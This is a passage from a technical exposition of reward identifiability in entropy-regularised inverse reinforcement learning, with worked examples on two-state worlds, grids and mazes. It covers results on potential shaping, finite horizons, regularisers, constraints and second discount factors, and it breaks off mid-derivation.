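Anyone who knew both the policy and the soft value function could calculate the reward from this equation. The observer knows only the policy. The central theorem of Cao and colleagues shows that the policy places no restriction at all on the soft value function. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, any discount factor below 1, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Then

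f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a] + v(s)

is the one reward for which π is the expert's policy and v is its soft value function.

The formula for a perfectly optimal expert, r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′) | s,a] − L(s,a), also applies here, with −λ log π(a|s) as the loss L(s,a). The policy therefore fixes every loss and leaves only the value function V free, whereas demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert also leave the size of the losses open.

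Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With S states and A actions, the reward has S × A entries. The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the policy provides S × (A − 1) independent numbers. The difference is S, one for each value of v. Giving the expert more actions does not reduce this difference, since each new action in a state adds one unknown reward and one observed probability.

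One of the S free numbers is harmless, because raising v by c in every state only adds the constant (1 − γ)c to the reward of every step, and this constant can't be determined from any behaviour. The other S − 1 numbers change the differences in reward between steps.

If two observers choose different functions v₁ and v₂, their rewards differ by exactly the average effect of potential shaping with Φ = v₂ − v₁. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem: the policy identifies the reward up to potential shaping. Shaping never changes this expert's policy, and by the theorem, any other change to r(s,a) in a fixed environment does. If the reward may also depend on the next state, successor redistribution also leaves the policy unchanged, because it changes that dependence but not the average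 over next states.

A Boltzmann-rational expert leaves the same number of unknowns. If the observer knows β, the expert's action probabilities determine the optimal advantage of every action, but the optimal value function V∗ can again be any function of the state. Econometricians had already reached an equivalent result for people who make a sequence of discrete choices.

All of this takes λ as known. Without it, the observer cannot determine the scale of the reward, just as with an unknown β.

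### Why every value function works

The rearranged softmax formula shows that every compatible reward has the stated form, which is half of the theorem. The other half, that every reward of this form is compatible, is less obvious. If we build f from an arbitrary v, the expert's soft value function under f might not be v, and the policy might then differ from π.

Cao and colleagues rule this out by calling the true soft value function V and showing that it must equal v. By definition, V satisfies

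V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( (f(s,a) + γE[V(s′) | s,a]) / λ )

Substituting the formula for f gives

V(s) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp( (γ/λ) E[V(s′) − v(s′) | s,a] )

Now let g(s) = (V(s) − v(s))/λ, which measures the disagreement between the two functions. Subtracting v(s), dividing by λ and taking exponentials turns the equation into

exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp( γE[g(s′) | s,a] )

It remains to show that g is zero in every state. Let m be the smallest value of g, and consider a state where g takes that value. Jensen's inequality states that the average of exponentials is at least the exponential of the average. Applied to the average over actions, it gives

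exp(m) ≥ exp( γ × the average of g over the next states ) ≥ exp(γm)

The second step holds because an average of g cannot be less than the minimum of g. So m ≥ γm, and since γ is less than 1, m cannot be negative.

Next let M be the largest value of g, and consider a state where g takes that value. This time Jensen's inequality applies to the average over next states:

exp(M) ≤ the average of exp(γg) over the next states ≤ exp(γM)

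So M ≤ γM, which means M cannot be positive. Since g is never negative or positive, it is zero everywhere, so V = v. Putting v back into the softmax formula then gives the policy π.

The proof depends on discounting, because with γ = 1 the two inequalities would reduce to m ≥ m and M ≤ M, which are always true.

### A random walker with a hidden preference

Suppose that the expert in the two-state world picks "stay" or "move" with equal probability in both states, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1. It appears to have no preferences. The theorem produces a compatible reward for any choice of v, and two choices show how different these can be:

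| Step | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 0 | v(A) = 0, v(B) = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| Move from A to B | −0.693 | −1.693 |
| Stay in B | −0.693 | 0.307 |
| Move from B to A | −0.693 | 1.307 |

The number −0.693 is log(1/2). Under the constant reward, the expert receives −0.693 at each step plus an entropy bonus of 0.693 for choosing evenly between two actions, so both states have value zero. All actions lead to the same total, so the expert chooses them with equal probability.

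The reward with v(B) = 2 needs a calculation for each state:

- In A, staying is worth −0.693 + 1/2 × 0 = −0.693, and moving is worth −1.693 + 1/2 × 2 = −0.693.
- In B, staying is worth 0.307 + 1/2 × 2 = 1.307, and moving is worth 1.307 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.307.

The two actions have equal soft Q-values in each state, so this expert also chooses each action half the time. Its soft values are log(2 × exp(−0.693)) = 0 in A and log(2 × exp(1.307)) = 2 in B, as the theorem states. The expert would much rather be in B, but the reward for moving there is 1 lower than the reward for staying in A, which cancels the discounted benefit of arriving. Similarly, the reward for leaving B is 1 higher than the reward for remaining, which cancels the discounted loss.

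These cancellations depend on the transition law. If the two actions swap effects while each keeps its reward, an expert with the constant reward still chooses evenly. An expert with the other reward now moves from A to B with probability 0.88 and stays in B with the same probability. Observing the original random walk for longer would not have helped predict which of these would happen.

### Fitting a reward to a known policy

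Cao and colleagues illustrated the problem numerically with a randomly generated environment of 10 states and 5 actions, with γ = 0.95 and λ = 1. They computed the expert's exact policy, then searched for a reward and a value function that reproduce it, minimising the squared differences between the true action probabilities and those from the softmax formula. They also used the exact transition law, so there was no statistical error.

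In six runs of 2,000 steps, each from a random starting point, the fitting error fell close to zero. The recovered policy's probabilities differed from the true ones by amounts on the order of 0.0001, but the recovered rewards and values did not match the true ones.

The theorem guarantees this outcome. The search adjusted 60 numbers, 50 for the reward and 10 for the value function, to match 50 probabilities. A ten-dimensional family of solutions fits perfectly, and nothing in the fitting error favours the true reward over the rest. The experiment is useful mainly as a warning about a common check. A researcher who confirms that a learned reward reproduces the expert's policy has confirmed only that the reward belongs to this family. (When Cao and colleagues added the policy for a second discount factor, the same kind of search recovered the reward up to a constant.)

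### Methods that treat the expert as myopic

The simplest choice of v is zero in every state, which makes the reward λ log π(a|s). All states are then equally valuable, so the expert has no reason to care where its actions lead. Cao and colleagues remark that many inverse reinforcement learning methods implicitly assume such a myopic expert.

The remark concerns maximum-entropy methods, which model whole trajectories instead of single choices. A standard version gives a trajectory the probability

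(ρ(s₀)/Z) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) × exp( Σₜ f(sₜ,aₜ) )

where ρ(s₀) is the probability of the starting state and Z is a single constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. An entropy-regularised expert generates the same trajectory with probability

ρ(s₀) × Πₜ P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ) π(aₜ|sₜ)

Matching these step by step makes π(a|s) proportional to exp(f(s,a)), which is the softmax formula with λ = 1 and a value function that is the same in every state.

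The expert that gains 1 from remaining in B shows what this assumption does to the inferred reward:

| Step | Actual reward | Myopic reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0 | −0.88 |
| Move from A to B | 0 | −0.53 |
| Stay in B | 1 | −0.23 |
| Move from B to A | 0 | −1.58 |

The expert leaves A only to reach B, but the myopic reward is higher for leaving A than for staying, regardless of where leaving leads. Both rewards produce the same policy, so the mistake doesn't affect predictions until the environment changes. If the two actions then swap effects while each keeps its reward, the expert will choose "stay" in A with probability 0.57, because that action now leads to B. The myopic reward still predicts 0.41. Its soft value function is zero under any transition law, so it always predicts that the expert's policy will stay the same.

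Behaviour cloning makes the same prediction, and the two approaches are closely related. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study an inverse method that searches for the reward under which the expert's behaviour is least suboptimal. They prove that when the search covers only myopic rewards, this method is equivalent to fitting the policy directly by maximum likelihood, a standard way to clone behaviour.

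Cao and colleagues find a similar result in an appendix on guided cost learning, an algorithm that Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016 for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They adapt its trajectory model to random transitions and let the reward vary with time. With unlimited data, the adapted method recovers Q − V, the soft advantage of each action, up to a constant for each time step. This equals the actual reward only if, at any given time, every state is worth the same to the expert.

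The charge of myopia fits some maximum-entropy methods better than others. When transitions are deterministic, the trajectory model is consistent with an expert that plans ahead, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. Without discounting, the values of successive states cancel along the path, much as they do in potential shaping. For a given starting state and a fixed terminal reward, a path's total actual reward and total myopic reward then differ only by a constant. Both rewards therefore fit the demonstrations equally well under this model, and the method need not return the myopic one. With random transitions the cancellation fails, because the state the expert reaches may be worth more or less than the average it planned for.

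Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart and colleagues developed in 2010, handles random transitions by computing how the expert values its future. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) note that this method provably recovers the reward up to potential shaping. The remaining ambiguity is the one in the theorem, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

### Quadratic rewards

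Kalman's original question concerned quadratic costs, and Cao and colleagues study a version of it with one continuous state and one continuous action. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus normally distributed noise, and the reward is quadratic in the state and action. The expert's policy is then a normal distribution whose mean is linear in the state.

With infinitely many states, the theorem's "one free number per state" would mean an entire free function. Requiring the reward to be quadratic narrows this considerably, because the soft value function must then be quadratic too:

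v(s) = β₂s² + β₁s + β₀

The observer can choose all three coefficients freely. Since β₀ only adds a constant to the reward, two of them matter. (The paper's general formula for these rewards prints γμ_s + 1 where its derivation gives γμ_s − 1, μ_s being the coefficient of the current state in the mean of the next one.)

For example, suppose that the next state is s + a plus noise of constant variance, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1. The expert draws its action from a normal distribution with mean −s/2 and variance 1, so on average it steers halfway back to zero at each step. Leaving out constants, both of these rewards are compatible with its behaviour:

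f(s,a) = −½(a + ½s)², with v(s) = 0

f(s,a) = −⅜s² − ¼a², with v(s) = −½s²

An engineer would probably guess the reward −⅜s² − ¼a², which penalises distance from zero and effort. The other reward penalises any departure from the rule "go halfway back", regardless of what the rule achieves. Adding the discounted value of the next state, ½ × −½(s + a)², to the engineer's reward gives −⅝s² − ½sa − ½a², which for a given s is largest at a = −s/2, the action the rule prescribes. Restricting rewards to quadratics therefore excludes many strange explanations of the behaviour but still allows the second, myopic one.

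### Continuous states and actions

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. Cao and colleagues expected it to extend to continuous settings with some technical care. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's 2026 paper proves a version for very general spaces, including the continuous ones common in robotics. This version covers tasks with a fixed number of steps and bounded rewards that may change from step to step.

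In that setting, two rewards lead to the same distribution over trajectories if and only if they differ by potential shaping, with a potential that may change from step to step, plus a bounded function that is zero, with probability 1, at the states and actions the expert encounters. This function can take any bounded values elsewhere because trajectories contain no information about places where the expert never goes. In a continuous space, any single point may have probability zero, so changing the reward only at that point does not affect the distribution over trajectories. If the observer knew the expert's softmax policy at every state, reachable or not, only the shaping part would remain.

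The paper also shows how quickly estimates of the identifiable part of the reward can improve with more demonstrations. It considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features. Changing the weights in some directions may leave behaviour the same, and those directions depend on the features and the environment but not on the true weights. With n demonstrations, the squared error in the remaining directions falls in proportion to 1/n, if the error in each direction is weighted by how strongly that direction affects behaviour. More demonstrations do not reduce the error in directions that have no effect on behaviour.

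### Other ways of spreading choices

The entropy bonus is one of several terms that researchers use to make an expert spread its choices over different actions. Such a term is called a regulariser. In their 2023 paper, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow any convex regulariser and also let the expert face safety constraints, each of which sets a limit on the expected discounted total of some cost. For a differentiable regulariser, and under a mild condition on the constraints, they show that the compatible rewards are exactly those of the form

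r(s,a) = h(s,a) + v(s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a] − L(s,a) + Σᵢ ξᵢcᵢ(s,a)

The terms have the following meanings:

- h is the gradient of the regulariser at the expert's behaviour, which the observer can calculate. For the entropy bonus, it is λ log π(a|s).
- v is an arbitrary function of the state, as before.
- L is zero for state-action pairs that occur in the expert's behaviour and can be any non-negative number for the others.
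- cᵢ is the cost that constraint i limits, and ξᵢ is a non-negative number that must be zero unless the expert is exactly at that limit.

Setting h to zero and dropping the constraints gives the formula for a perfectly optimal expert. With the entropy bonus and no constraints, L disappears because the expert takes every action, and the formula becomes Cao and colleagues' theorem.

L returns when the regulariser lets the expert give an action zero probability. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 0 and 2. With only one state, potential shaping can only add a constant to both rewards. Under the entropy bonus with λ = 1, the expert chooses the better action with probability 0.88, and an observer can recover the difference of 2 exactly. They then replace the entropy bonus with a penalty of half the sum of the squared probabilities. The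 expert then always takes the better action, and the observer learns only that its reward is higher by at least 1.

This penalty hides the difference between two actions' rewards only when that difference is large. If the rewards had been 0 and 0.5, the expert would have chosen the actions with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75, and the observer could have recovered the difference exactly. Exact recovery is guaranteed for all rewards only if the regulariser always keeps every action in use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that a regulariser does this if its gradient grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero. The entropy bonus meets this condition, since log π(a|s) tends to minus infinity. The squared penalty doesn't, and neither does sparse Tsallis entropy, which researchers use because it lets an expert drop poor actions.

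### Safety constraints

A constraint can hide part of the reward even when the expert uses every action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour return to the one-state example with the entropy bonus and rewards of 0 and 2, but now forbid the expert to choose the better action with probability above 0.75. Without this constraint, the expert would choose that action with probability 0.88, so it now chooses it with probability 0.75.

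An observer who doesn't know about the limit would apply the usual formula and infer a reward difference of log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. If they knew about it, they could conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because raising the better action's reward further would not change what the expert does. The limit doesn't cause this problem if the expert never reaches it.

The difference of 1.10 reproduces the behaviour without any constraint. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, with a strictly convex regulariser, a constrained expert always behaves like an unconstrained one whose reward has been reduced by some penalty for each limited cost. Here the penalty for choosing the better action is 0.90. Ignoring the constraint therefore works for imitation, but the inferred reward mixes what the expert wants with what it is allowed to do. If someone later removes the limit, that reward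 predicts that the expert will still choose the better action 75% of the time, but it will actually choose it 88% of the time.

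## Tasks with a known end: when the transition graph determines the reward

A policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, which represents the future reward the expert expects from that state. If the task ends after a known number of steps, each choice leaves fewer steps to come, and the last choice leaves none. The expert therefore compares only immediate rewards when making the last choice, and an observer can use that choice to interpret the earlier ones.

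Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume an entropy-regularised expert that makes a fixed number of decisions, a reward function that stays the same from step to step, and no further reward once the task ends. For many environments with deterministic transitions, they prove that the expert's behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant.

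Both this result and the theorem of Cao and colleagues from the same year are correct, even though the theorem leaves one number per state undetermined for the same kind of expert. The two results differ in what the observer knows about the end of the task.

### The last two decisions

The random walker in the two-state world chooses "stay" and "move" with equal probability in both states. A constant reward explains this behavior. So does a reward that favors B, which gives −0.693 for staying in A, −1.693 for moving to B, 0.307 for staying in B and 1.307 for moving to A. Suppose the expert has this second reward, starts in A and makes only two decisions, with γ = 1/2 and λ = 1 as before.

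At the last decision, the soft Q-values are the rewards. Staying in A has a reward 1 higher than moving, and the reverse holds in B, so an expert stays in A or moves from B with probability 0.731. With one decision left, the soft values are log(exp(−0.693) + exp(−1.693)) = −0.380 in A and, by the same calculation, 1.620 in B.

The first decision takes these values into account:

- Staying in A is worth −0.693 + 1/2 × (−0.380) = −0.883.
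- Moving to B is worth −1.693 + 1/2 × 1.620 = −0.883.

The expert therefore makes its first choice evenly, as the random walker does.

An observer who sees these probabilities can work backwards. The last choices show that staying pays 1 more than moving in A and 1 less than moving in B. Since the first choice is even, the discounted advantage of being in B for the last decision must make up for the 1 that the expert gives up by moving there. B must therefore be worth 2 more than A with one decision left. At that point a state's soft value equals r(s,a) − log π(a|s) for either action, so

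r(B,stay) − r(A,stay) = 2 + log 0.269 − log 0.731 = 1

This fixes all four rewards up to a constant. Relative to staying in A, the reward is −1 for moving to B, 1 for staying in B and 2 for moving to A. An expert with the constant reward would have chosen evenly at the last decision too, so two decisions are enough to tell the two explanations apart.

### Two degrees of identifiability

Kim and colleagues distinguish learning the total reward of a trajectory from learning the reward of each step. The total for a trajectory τ is r(τ) = r(s₀,a₀) + γr(s₁,a₁) + γ²r(s₂,a₂) + …, up to the last decision.

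An environment with a given horizon is *weakly identifiable* if the expert's behaviour determines the total rewards of all feasible trajectories from the same starting state, up to a shared constant. It is *strongly identifiable* if the behaviour determines the reward of every state and action up to a single constant. Strong identifiability implies weak identifiability because all trajectories have the same number of steps, so adding a constant to every reward changes each total by the same amount.

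The converse fails. An expert that starts in A and makes one decision reveals how much more reward one action gives than the other. There are only two feasible trajectories, so this determines their total rewards, but the rewards in B could still be anything.

Deterministic transitions with a fixed starting state guarantee the weak form. An expert in such an environment can choose a whole trajectory as freely as it chooses an action, because nothing interferes with its plan. With λ = 1, it follows a feasible trajectory with probability

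p(τ) = exp(r(τ))/Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. If one trajectory is twice as likely as another, its total is higher by log 2.

This formula relies on a detail of Kim and colleagues' set-up, which discounts the reward but not the entropy bonus. Cao and colleagues discount both, and the calculation for the random walker did the same. The conclusion still holds. With deterministic transitions, each choice satisfies λ log π_t(a|s) = r(s,a) + γV_{t+1}(s′) − V_t(s), where V_t is the soft value function at step t. Adding these up along a trajectory, each with its discount, cancels the intermediate values just as in potential shaping:

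Σₜ γᵗ λ log π_t(aₜ|sₜ) = r(τ) − V₀(s₀)

The observer knows the left-hand side, and V₀(s₀) is the same for every trajectory from the same starting state.

### When the expert cannot steer

Random transitions can destroy even weak identifiability. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action in every state leads to each state with equal probability. The reward is 10 higher in one state, x*, than in the others, regardless of the action. The expert cannot influence how often it visits x*, so it chooses its actions uniformly at random to maximize its entropy bonus.

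An expert with a constant reward would behave the same way. Under the first reward, a trajectory that visits x* has a higher total than one that doesn't, but under the constant reward all trajectories have the same total. The behaviour therefore doesn't determine the totals, and a longer task would not change this.

Kim and colleagues also use this example to show that the trajectory formula behind standard maximum-entropy methods can fail when transitions are random. Without discounting, the formula implies that one extra visit to x* makes a trajectory e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely, but no policy can produce such frequencies in this environment. If the formula were right, the argument that shows deterministic environments are weakly identifiable would also apply to every environment with random transitions.

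### From totals to single steps

Once the observer knows each trajectory's total reward, finding the reward of each step is a problem in linear algebra. Without discounting, the total is the sum of each state-action pair's reward times the number of times the trajectory uses that pair, so each feasible trajectory gives one linear equation. For a weakly identifiable environment with one starting state, Kim and colleagues show that strong identifiability holds exactly when the matrix of these counts has as many linearly independent rows as there are state-action pairs.

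Whether the trajectories are varied enough depends on which moves are possible. Kim and colleagues represent the possible moves in a *domain graph*. Each vertex is a state-action pair, and an edge runs from (s,a) to (s′,a′) if taking action a in s can lead to s′. The two-state world has four vertices with two outgoing edges each. Their results use these properties of the graph:

- It is *strongly connected* if a path leads from every vertex to every other.
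- It is *coverable* in t steps if, from some starting vertex, the expert could be at any vertex after exactly t steps.
- It is *periodic* if some whole number above 1 divides the length of every cycle, and *aperiodic* otherwise.

In the two-state world, an expert that starts by staying in A must be at one of the two vertices for A after one step. After two steps it could be at any of the four vertices, so the graph is coverable in two steps.

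The main theorem applies to weakly identifiable environments with a strongly connected graph. If the graph is coverable in t steps, the environment is strongly identifiable for every task of at least 2t + 1 decisions. Without coverability, it isn't strongly identifiable at any horizon. The bound is not tight, since it is five decisions for the two-state world above, where two were enough.

A strongly connected graph is coverable exactly when it is aperiodic. Suppose an expert can return to its starting vertex by a cycle of two steps or a cycle of three. By combining these cycles, it can return after any number of steps from two upwards. It can therefore use up spare time before heading to a nearby vertex, and arrive when it would have reached a distant one. If all cycles have even lengths, this fails because the expert can reach some vertices only at even times and others only at odd times.

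### Why the mouse should be able to stand still

A grid where the expert must move to a neighbouring square at every step is periodic. If the squares are coloured like a chessboard, every move changes the colour, so every cycle has an even length.

Cao and colleagues describe a change to the reward that leaves no trace in such an environment. Add c to every reward on the black squares and subtract c/γ from every reward on the white ones. A trajectory that starts on a black square then gains

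c − γ(c/γ) + γ²c − γ³(c/γ) + …

Each pair of terms cancels. If the number of decisions is odd, one term remains at the end, and it is the same for every trajectory from that colour. The expert therefore makes the same choices for any c, and the observer sees no difference. For example, with γ = 1/2 and c = 100, the reward rises by 100 on black squares and falls by 200 on white squares.

The subtraction only keeps the totals from changing. Adding c to the black squares alone would be just as undetectable from demonstrations, because every trajectory from a given square visits black squares at the same times.

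If the expert can stand still on even one square, the colours no longer alternate. Standing still is a cycle of length 1, and a strongly connected graph with such a cycle is always aperiodic. For a neuroscientist who wants to infer what male mice value from how they move through a maze containing cheese, the scents of females, and traps, Kim and colleagues therefore recommend an entropy-regularised model and a maze in which the mouse can stay where it is.

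The advice covers only the shape of the maze, but the model also assumes that the mouse plans for a definite last decision and cares about nothing afterwards. If the session had the same probability of ending at every step, the mouse would in effect be discounting an endless task, and one number per state would again be undetermined. The assumption also fails if the mouse expects food in its home cage or a fright when it is picked up, because it then has something to gain or lose after the last step.

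Kim and colleagues also provide a test for strongly connected graphs, which uses Eric Denardo's 1977 algorithm to find the greatest common divisor of all cycle lengths. If the divisor is 1 and the environment is weakly identifiable, a long enough task identifies the reward. The running time is proportional to the number of edges. A deterministic maze with 100 squares and five actions has 500 vertices and 2,500 edges, so the test is nearly instant.

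If the graph isn't strongly connected, coverability still guarantees strong identifiability in a long enough task, provided the environment is weakly identifiable. Kim and colleagues give a slower test for coverability, based on powers of the transition matrix. But coverability is no longer necessary. Suppose an expert starts in either of two rooms, can wait there, and can leave for a common hall but never return. It can't reach both rooms from any starting point, so the graph is not coverable. Trajectories from each room still determine that room's rewards relative to the hall's, and therefore relative to the other room's.

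### Full access and full action rank

Cao and colleagues extend the result to random transitions. They also allow the expert to receive a terminal reward g(s) for ending the task in state s, as long as the observer knows g. Kim and colleagues' setting is the case where g is zero everywhere.

Let the expert make T decisions, starting in state s₀, in an environment with N states. Cao and colleagues define two conditions:

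- The environment has *full access* if every state has some chance of being the one where the expert makes its last decision.
- To check for *full action rank*, fix a sequence of actions in advance and list the expected number of discounted visits to each state. The environment has full action rank if N of the lists from different sequences are linearly independent.

Under these conditions, the policy at every step and the terminal reward together determine the reward up to a constant. If full access holds but full action rank does not, the reward is not identifiable.

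The proof generalises the two-decision calculation. Let v(s) be the soft value of state s with one decision left. Rearranging the softmax formula for that decision gives

r(s,a) = v(s) + λ log π_{T−1}(a|s) − γE[g(s′) | s,a]

so the observer only needs the N numbers in v. At every earlier step, the same formula connects the values at that step to those at the next:

V_t(s) = r(s,a) − λ log π_t(a|s) + γE[V_{t+1}(s′) | s,a]

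This holds for every action, not only for the best one, because the expert's probabilities compensate exactly for the differences between actions. The observer can therefore choose any sequence of actions and apply the equation repeatedly from the first step to the last. The result is

V₀(s₀) = Σ_s n(s)v(s) + G

where n(s) is the expected number of discounted visits to s under that sequence, and G is a number the observer can calculate. The left-hand side is the same for every sequence, so each new sequence gives another equation for v. If N of the lists are independent, the equations determine v up to a constant.

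In the two-state world with two decisions, starting with "stay" gives 1.5 discounted visits to A and none to B. Starting with "move" gives 1 visit to A and 0.5 to B. These two lists of visit counts are linearly independent, which is why two decisions were enough. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action sequence gives the same list, because the expert's actions don't affect where it goes.

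Cao and colleagues illustrate their conditions with an example that has three states and no discounting. The expert can go from A to B or C, from B only to A, and from C only to B. The following table lists every route of four or five decisions from A.

| Decisions | Route | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | A, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
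| 4 | A, C, B, A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | A, B, A, B, A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | A, B, A, C, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, B, A, B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | A, C, B, A, C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With four decisions, the expert may make its last choice in any of the three states, so full access holds. But every route visits A exactly twice, so raising all rewards in A by the same amount would raise every total equally, and the observer could not detect the change. With five decisions, one route visits A three times. Three of the lists are then independent, and the reward is identifiable.

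Cao and colleagues use seven decisions for this example because their general construction guarantees that seven are enough. They take the shortest route to each state and lengthen it with cycles until all the routes have the same length. If two cycles through the starting state have lengths with no common factor, the construction needs the product of those lengths plus the length of the longest shortest route, which here is 2 × 3 + 1 = 7 decisions. If the expert can stand still in the starting state, it needs only one decision more than the length of the longest shortest route.

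The same bounds apply with random transitions if, in each state, the expert has as many actions with linearly independent next-state probabilities as there are possible next states. The observer can then combine the actions' probabilities to reproduce a deterministic move. For example, if one action leads to B with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.3, and both otherwise lead to A, then taking 1.4 times the first action's probabilities and subtracting 0.4 times the second's gives a probability of 1 for B and 0 for A.

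Such combinations also magnify errors in the estimated policy. If the two actions led to B with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, the multipliers would be 25.5 and −24.5, so small errors could make the recovered values badly wrong even though the reward would still be identifiable in theory.

### A test for random transitions

Kim and colleagues left open when, if ever, environments with random transitions are weakly identifiable. Cao and colleagues' conditions already provide examples, since strong identifiability implies weak identifiability. *Learning True Objectives* (Shehab, Aspeel and colleagues, 2024) gives exact conditions for both forms in any task with finitely many states, actions and steps.

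For every action in every state the expert can reach at each step, an equation connects the values at that step to those at the next. These equations are linear in the unknown rewards and values, so linear algebra gives every change to the unknowns that keeps all the equations true. The reward parts of those changes are exactly the reward changes that leave the expert's behaviour the same at every step. If they are all constants, the environment is strongly identifiable. It is weakly identifiable if each of them changes the total reward of all trajectories from the same starting state by the same amount.

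The strong test takes much less computation than checking full action rank by listing action sequences. With four actions and 15 decisions, there are 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, sequences that could give different lists of visits. For a grid of 25 squares, Shehab and colleagues' strong test needs at most 1,500 equations with 475 unknowns. Their weak test is harder because it may have to go through every feasible trajectory, though they reduce the memory it needs by checking trajectories one at a time.

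The strong test shows that a 5 × 5 grid with 15 decisions is strongly identifiable from any starting square. Each of the four actions moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9. Otherwise, the agent moves at random to a neighbouring square or stays where it is. Cao and colleagues' condition on the number of actions would not have established this identifiability, because a square in the middle has five possible next states but only four actions.

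When Shehab and colleagues removed the chance of staying in the same square, strong identifiability failed. Every move, even a random one, again took the agent to a square of the opposite colour, as on a chessboard.

Two other changes made the reward unidentifiable. In one version, the agent starts inside a strip of squares that it can leave but never re-enter. In the other, it starts in the bottom left corner and has to travel up a corridor along the left edge before it can turn into the rest of the grid. In both cases, the undetermined rewards are those of the squares in the strip or corridor. The agent has to travel up the corridor whatever it wants, so its behaviour can't show whether it likes being there.

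### What happens after the last step

The two theorems from 2021 differ in what the observer sees. In Cao and colleagues' theorem for endless tasks, the observer sees one set of action probabilities per state. In a task with a known end, the expert's choices in the same state can change as time runs out, and each step gives the observer new information about the same reward.

A finite horizon alone would not provide this information, because if the reward may change at every step, each step adds as many unknowns as it helps to resolve. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* that one free value function per step then remains. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's result for tasks of fixed length has the same form.

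The observer can partly check the assumption of an unchanging reward. An expert that starts in A in the two-state world and makes three decisions reveals five separate probabilities, one for the first decision and two for each of the others. An unchanging reward has only three adjustable numbers, apart from the constant, so most patterns of behaviour would rule it out. But in an endless task, every policy that gives all actions a positive probability has some unchanging reward that fits it.

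The observer also has to know the terminal reward. Suppose the random walker with the hidden preference for B again has two decisions to make, but now receives 0 for finishing in A and 2 for finishing in B. These are the walker's soft values for the two states when the task never ends, so it makes its last choice as it would in that case, evenly in both states. The soft values with one decision left are again 0 in A and 2 in B, so the first choice is even too, and the same would hold for any number of decisions. An observer who assumed that the task ended without a terminal reward would infer the constant reward, which would fit the behaviour perfectly.

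An observer who assumes the wrong terminal reward cannot detect the mistake from any amount of data. If the true terminal reward is g and the observer assumes g′, the true reward can be shaped with the potential Φ = g − g′. Shaping lowers the value of each state by Φ at every step, including the last, so the shaped reward combined with g′ produces the same choices as the true reward combined with g. When the other conditions for identifiability hold, the observer will recover this shaped reward. The unknown terminal reward plays the same role here as the free function in Cao and colleagues' theorem for endless tasks.

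Even an observer who knows the terminal reward may have little evidence. If the random walker makes 1,000 decisions with no terminal reward, it chooses evenly in the first 999 and shows its preference only in the last, because B is worth exactly 2 more than A whenever at least one decision is left. In other environments the ending affects more decisions, but with discounting, each step back from the end multiplies its influence on the expert's values by at most γ. With γ = 0.95, less than 1% of that influence remains 100 steps before the end.

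Cao and colleagues point out that estimating the policy in a finite task requires many separate trajectories, whereas one long trajectory is enough in an endless task. For the random walker, each run of 1,000 decisions contains one informative choice, the last, so a recording that stops a step early misses it.

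## More observations: other discount factors and other environments

An endless task has no last choice from which an observer could infer the expert's immediate rewards. But the observer may be able to watch a second expert with the same reward who discounts the future differently or acts under a different transition law. Cao and colleagues prove that the two experts' policies together usually identify the reward up to a constant.

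### A second discount factor

With γ = 1/2 and λ = 1, both a constant reward and the reward that favours B explain the random walker's even choices in the two-state world.

The two reward functions lead to different behavior when γ changes. Under the constant reward, all actions lead to the same total at any discount factor, so the expert keeps choosing evenly. Under the other reward, a step from B earns 2 more than a step from A to the same destination, so the value of B is 2 higher than that of A at any discount factor. Going to B instead of A lowers the immediate reward by 1 and raises the discounted future value by 2γ, so the net advantage is 2γ − 1 from either state.

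| Discount factor | Advantage of going to B | Probability of choosing B | Same probability under the constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.50 |

An expert with γ = 0 considers only the immediate reward of each action. The preference for B is undetectable only at γ = 0.5, where the penalty and the discounted benefit cancel.

### The equations behind the theorem

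An observer who knows both policies can work backwards to the reward. Let π, γ and v be the first expert's policy, discount factor and soft value function, and mark the second expert's with a tilde. Each policy gives a formula for the reward in terms of an unknown value function. The experts share the reward, so the two formulas must agree for every state and action:

λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′) | s,a] + v(s) = λ log π̃(a|s) − γ̃Ẽ[ṽ(s′) | s,a] + ṽ(s)

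With S states and A actions, this gives S × A linear equations in 2S unknown values.

In the two-state world, suppose the first expert has γ = 0.5 and chooses A and B with equal probability, and the second has γ̃ = 0.9 and chooses B with probability 0.69. Let d = v(B) − v(A) for the first expert, and let d̃ be the corresponding difference for the second.

- Subtracting the equation for staying in A from the one for moving from B to A leaves d = d̃.
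- Subtracting the equation for staying in A from the one for moving from A to B leaves −0.5d = log(0.69/0.31) − 0.9d̃, where the logarithm is 0.8.

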